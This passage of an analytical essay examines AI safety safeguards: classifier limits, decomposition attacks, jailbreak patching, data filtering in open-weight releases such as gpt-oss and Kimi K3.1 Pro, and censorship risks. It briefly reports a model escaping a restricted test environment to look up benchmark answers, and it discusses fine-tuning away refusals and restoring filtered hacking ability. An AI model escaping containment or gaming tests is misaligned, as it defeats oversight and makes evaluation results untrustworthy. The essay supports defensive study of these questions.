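Anthropic's billing rules also hint at where false alarms are more common. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, the company charges for some requests that it blocks before any answer. The charge applies to biology, copying attempts and AI development, where the company says its false-alarm rates are lowest. Cybersecurity isn't on the list, which is consistent with Google's results.

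### Theoretical limits

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) showed that filtering text by its meaning can be an undecidable problem, which means that no classifier can correctly separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones in every case. This limit arises for much the same reason that no program can predict what every other program will do.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved a result closer to the systems above. If certain problems in cryptography are as hard as experts believe, some language models can understand harmful requests that a filter with less computing power can't distinguish from harmless ones. They also found a setting in which filtering the answers would take too much computation to be feasible. These results are a problem for designs that save money by using a filter much smaller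 than the chatbot.

The proof shows that such requests can exist, not that they are easy to find for a particular chatbot. Known attacks also seem to make the model less accurate. Ball and colleagues' conclusion is about filters that work from outside the model, whereas a probe uses the model's own activations. If the chatbot has decoded a disguised request, a probe may be able to detect its meaning from those activations with very little extra computation. This may fail, because the developer fits the probe to known examples, and Google's probe missed two fifths of the disguised attacks.

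Glukhov and colleagues point out that harmless answers can add up to a harmful one. Suppose a company's chatbot must not reveal that a factory is about to close. It might tell one person that the lease ends in June, another that the factory has stopped hiring, and a third that a supplier's contract won't be renewed. Each answer is harmless alone, but anyone who collects all three can guess the secret. A classifier that scores one exchange at a time would flag none of them. Blocking every answer that could help someone guess would make the chatbot useless for ordinary questions about the factory.

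For weapons, this limit is less serious with novices than with experts, because a novice usually doesn't know which pieces to ask for or how they fit together.

### Changing the safeguard after release

The theorems concern a fixed filter and a single decision, but a company that serves a model can keep records and respond to what it finds. Suppose a harmless user sends 100 requests, each with an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm. The chance of three or more flags is about one in 6,500. A user who sends 100 harmful requests would get about 95 flags. Several flags are therefore much better evidence than one, though among a million harmless users about 150 would still reach three by chance. Harmless users whose jobs involve viruses or network security would reach three much more often, because the same kind of question would trigger the same mistake every day.

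OpenAI relies on this kind of evidence as well as on blocking, an approach it set out in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), AI agents and human reviewers look for users trying to misuse the models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. They can combine information from several accounts, which might catch someone who spreads a project over many harmless-looking conversations. The company also gives vetted security experts and life scientists, whom the classifiers would otherwise flag most often, access to stronger abilities through separate programmes called Daybreak and Rosalind.

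When the developer discovers a successful jailbreak, it can also add examples to the classifier's training data, retrain the classifier and replace the old one without changing the chatbot. The jailbreak may then stop working for everyone, even if it took 30 hours to find.

If a customer fine-tunes a chatbot that the developer hosts, a separate classifier still works as before because its weights haven't changed. But a probe depends on the chatbot's activations, which fine-tuning can alter, so the developer should test it again and may have to refit it. The developer can enforce either kind of classifier only on a model it runs, since anyone running published weights can leave the classifier out.

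Logging and updating help only after the company notices a problem, and closing an account doesn't take back answers the chatbot has already given. These measures protect well against harms that require long, repeated use, such as a fraud campaign or months of laboratory help, but much less against a short piece of information that is dangerous the first time it gets out.

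## Open-weight releases that relied on data filtering

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer rely on classifiers, account bans or later updates, so it has to judge before release how dangerous others could make the model. OpenAI and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI filtered training data for large open-weight models. OpenAI then fine-tuned its model to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it, while Moonshot measured how much its filter had reduced its model's hacking ability.

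### gpt-oss and the worst case

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 in two sizes, with about 117 billion and 21 billion weights. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes filtering harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biology, out of the pretraining data. OpenAI reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that it had built for an earlier model, GPT-4o. It also trained gpt-oss to refuse harmful requests, but assumed that an attacker would remove the refusals.

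In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI simulated an attacker with plenty of skill and computing power. They rewarded the larger model for complying with unsafe requests. For biology, they also trained it to browse the web and do tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string.

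The fine-tuned model did worse in both fields than o3, one of the strongest models OpenAI hosted at the time. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help with making a known biological threat. In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss was at most slightly more capable than other open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

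Kyle O'Brien, who led the biology-filtering experiment and now stresses that filtering alone is not enough, has described OpenAI's filtering results as negative. The comparisons with o3 and other open-weight models can't show that by themselves, because those models differ from gpt-oss in much more than their training data. Isolating the filter's effect requires an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, as in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. The results still give some reason for pessimism, because even after filtering, an attacker with a browser and expert material could bring gpt-oss up to about the level of the best open-weight models in biology. This fits the earlier finding that filtered models can readily use information in the prompt.

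OpenAI therefore justified releasing gpt-oss mainly by pointing to the model's limited ability after fine-tuning. Such a test can justify a release even if the filter achieved nothing, but its result may not hold for long, because OpenAI can't withdraw the weights and attackers can fine-tune them years later with better methods and data.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion weights but uses about 104 billion at a time. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 trained further, with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of types of tasks.

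Hacking ability rose steadily as this training grew. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a commentary on the announcement (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the increase to security-related text in the mid-training data, which is used between pretraining and the final stages, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both for the open-weight release and kept the general coding tasks.

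The filter was therefore applied late. K3.1 Pro is built on K3, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. Rathi and Radford's medical filter was also much less effective when it started late.

#### The exploit test

Moonshot measured the effect with an internal test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. To pass, it had to make the program run code of its choice while the usual protections were on, and it had three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives Moonshot's scores for two other open-weight models as well:

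| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The score rose by 47.7 points from K3 to K3.1 Pro and would have risen by 57.2 without the filtering, so filtering prevented only about a sixth of the increase. Most of the new hacking ability must have come from other training, such as general coding, or from security material that the filter missed.

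The number of failures did double, from 9.5 to 19 per cent of tasks. To see what that means for an attacker, suppose that all the tasks are equally hard and that each attempt is independent. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, the chance of solving a task within three is

1 − (1 − p)³

This gives a p of about 54 per cent for the unfiltered version and 43 per cent for the released one. The released model would need between four and five attempts to match the unfiltered one's success rate in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and the model may fail at some however often it tries. But a few extra attempts are a small obstacle for an attacker who can run the model all night.

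The test may understate what the filter achieved. The model gets the code and a hint, and the flaws are recent, so success depends more on skill at reading and testing code than on remembering facts about old attacks. Those facts are easier to filter out than that skill.

#### Coding ability and further training

K3.1 Pro is better at programming than K3. On Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, it scored 61.2 per cent, compared with 55.95 for K3. On a public test of command-line work, it scored 65.7 per cent, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2. But K3.1 Pro also had far more reinforcement learning than K3, so these scores don't isolate the filter's effect on programming ability. To measure that effect, Moonshot would have to run the coding tests on the two versions it compared on exploits.

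Maier doesn't mention any attempt to restore the lost ability by fine-tuning when describing Moonshot's cyber measures. The experiments on biology and medicine can't show whether this would work, because they tested knowledge from text, while part of Moonshot's filter removed practice at a skill.

We can at least estimate the cost of a fine-tuning run as long as the one O'Brien and colleagues used. With 104 billion active weights and 300 million tokens, the rule of thumb gives

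6 × 104 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations

or about $600 at the prices assumed earlier. The practical difficulty is the size of the model. At one byte per weight, which is the precision listed on the download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the weights fill the memory of 35 H100 processors. Training all of them takes several times as much memory. This would stop most individuals, but a company or a well-funded criminal group could rent the machines. Whether 300 million tokens would be enough to restore the ability is unknown.

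#### After the weights came out

Moonshot had promised the weights by November 4. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the next day that they were available on Hugging Face and that Huawei had announced support for running the model on its own chips. Outside researchers can now test the released model, but to check the 9.5-point difference they would also need the version Moonshot trained without removing the data.

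The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart had already tested K3 together, and NIST, the US standards agency, published the results. K3 was much worse at developing exploits than the strongest recent models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. K3's safeguards did not stop any of these attempts.

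Filtering security material out of K3.1 Pro's training data does not directly reduce that willingness to attack. Constantin notes that K3 also got out of a restricted test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. Such behaviour depends on a model's propensities as well as its hacking ability.

### What "filtered for safety" covers

GovAI's survey of current practice adds testing before deployment to four other kinds of safeguard: filtering training data, later training, monitoring and access control. The test results help a developer decide whether to release a model, on what conditions and with which safeguards. A developer planning an open-weight release cannot rely on monitoring or access control, and can only filter the training data, train the model further or decide not to publish it. The developer therefore also loses the filtering of inputs and outputs, which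 Epoch AI found in nearly all the leading language models that had any safeguards.

Data filtering is hard to compare between developers because the phrase can describe very different work. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) lists the established practices as removing duplicates, personal details, poor-quality pages and websites with unsafe or adult content. One common method counts "dirty words" to find adult sites missing from a blocklist. A developer could do all of this and still train on every published paper about growing viruses. A company's claim that it filtered its data for safety is therefore of little use unless the company says which subjects it removed.

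Refusal rates are easier to publish, but they measure something else. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) introduces Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion weights. Its summary reports that Beam refused or redirected 88.9 per cent of harmful requests in a safety test and complied with 81.5 per cent of harmless ones. Any other open-weight model in the comparison with a higher refusal rate complied with fewer harmless requests.

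These figures measure how Beam behaves before anyone changes it, but not what it knows. They are useful to a company putting the model in a product. If ordinary traffic resembled the test, Beam would fail to comply with nearly one harmless request in five, which would annoy users. In the experiments described earlier, fine-tuning often weakened refusal training, sometimes even when the fine-tuning data was school mathematics. Reflection also reports tests of biological, chemical and cyber abilities, which are more relevant to someone who plans to retrain the model.

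Moonshot's pair of exploit scores is more informative than a statement that data was filtered, because it shows which subject was filtered and measures the effect. Maier suggests asking other developers for the same comparison. The comparison would be much more useful if it included a score after fine-tuning.

### Should developers limit what they publish?

Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The company says some proprietary models released at least three months before K3.1 Pro are still better at hacking. Moonshot also argues that capability should spread gradually, and that open-weight models help defenders, for example by checking old software that rarely gets a security review.

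A delay can give the owners of a program time to find and repair flaws with a stronger served model before attackers get a similar model without restrictions. Waiting also leaves the developer free to publish later, whereas it can't undo a premature release. The extra months help most with actively maintained software. Owners of neglected systems may not use them, although they are the people Moonshot hopes to help with open weights.

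The weakness of Moonshot's rule is that it compares new releases with proprietary models. A proprietary model may be better at writing exploits, but its provider can block requests, watch for suspicious accounts and retrain its classifiers. An attacker may therefore get more help from a somewhat weaker model that has none of these controls. Comparing a new release with the best existing open-weight model would be a stricter test. By Moonshot's own figures, K3.1 Pro would have scored higher than any other open-weight model in the table without the filter, but scored below DeepSeek's model with it. The filter's modest reduction therefore made a difference to the decision under this stricter test.

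Both rules allow the danger to grow over time. If the strongest models improve, a developer can stay behind them and still release a model far more capable than last year's, as Moonshot did when its exploit score rose from 33 to 81 per cent. A limit based on what the model could enable people to do, such as the one OpenAI applied to gpt-oss, doesn't rise automatically when competitors' models improve.

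Governments may also set limits. AsiaOne reports that in October 2026 China proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding software flaws. The draft was open for public comment when Moonshot announced the model.

### The same tools in a censor's hands

A filter that removes instructions for a weapon can also remove accounts of a massacre. Ball and Hackemann argue that researchers who improve safeguards are unintentionally improving tools for censorship and manipulation. They count a use of these tools as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as access to information, or if it serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who can't see or challenge the decision.

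They compare what someone would need in order to control a model at each stage:

| | Data filtering | Later training | Controls on the running system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Pretraining process | Model weights | Running system |
| Computing power | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of changing it | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
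| Depth of the change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

Controls on the running system include output classifiers and system prompts, which are hidden instructions a provider puts before the user's conversation. The last row is broadly consistent with the experiments on biology text, where filtering withstood much more fine-tuning than circuit breaking did. Filtering's durability is an advantage for a government that wants to hide something.

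#### Cases at each stage

Ball and Hackemann cite Financial Times reporting that Chinese AI companies remove "problematic" information from their training data and compile lists of forbidden keywords. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, has built a "mainstream values corpus" for training local models. Researchers found that some Western models give censored answers to questions in simplified Chinese, apparently because Chinese censorship had already filtered so much of the text available in that language for training.

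For later training, China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions that test whether a model gives "safe" answers, and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of the prompts it must refuse concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Developers use the same refusal training to stop chatbots from helping with nerve agents.

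Controls on a running system are the easiest to observe. Financial Times journalists watched a Chinese chatbot, Yi-large, write an answer critical of President Xi and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because an output filter had caught it. In the United States, Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers from the chatbot Grok that he disagreed with. Changes to Grok's system prompt shifted its answers quickly, but some also led it to praise Hitler. A single person can change what millions of users read within hours, although outsiders can notice the change just as quickly.

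#### How strong is the objection?

Ball and Hackemann consider two replies. The first is that governments that want to censor AI have other means, including banning foreign models altogether, as China does in practice. This is true, but a ban is visible and filtering may not be. The second is that courts and constitutions in democracies restrict what a government can suppress. That protection depends on enforcement, and in the United States the right to free speech may even protect a company that slants its own model.

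Some people would go further and stop this research. They argue that adults should decide for themselves what to read, and that jailbreaks help protect freedom, much as VPNs help people get around internet censorship. Ball and Hackemann disagree, because models without safeguards can help criminals and terrorists and have already harmed vulnerable users. They want independent audits of how companies train their models, better tests for political suppression, and enough competing models to give users a choice.

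Data filtering poses a particular problem for the insurance argument because a jailbreak can get a model to reveal what it was trained to hide, but not an event it never learned about. The user could paste in an account of the event, as O'Brien and colleagues' testers did with biology abstracts, but someone whose internet is censored may not have an account to paste and may not know that anything is missing.

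Open weights partly address censorship, because people abroad can fine-tune a censored model on the missing history and republish it. The low cost of fine-tuning helps them, though it also makes it easier to restore weapons knowledge that was filtered out. Methods that make removed knowledge harder to restore would also hinder efforts to undo censorship. Limits on open-weight releases could leave users with fewer alternatives to a censored model, though a limit on exploit-writing need not affect what a model can tell people about politics.

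Filtering works the same way whether or not its purpose is legitimate, so people outside the company need to know what it removed. If the company had filtered out a political subject, a published list of topics and keywords would expose the censorship immediately. But a detailed list of filtered weapons material could point misusers to the most useful documents, which is a reason to show that list to independent auditors and publish only the subjects and the measured effects.
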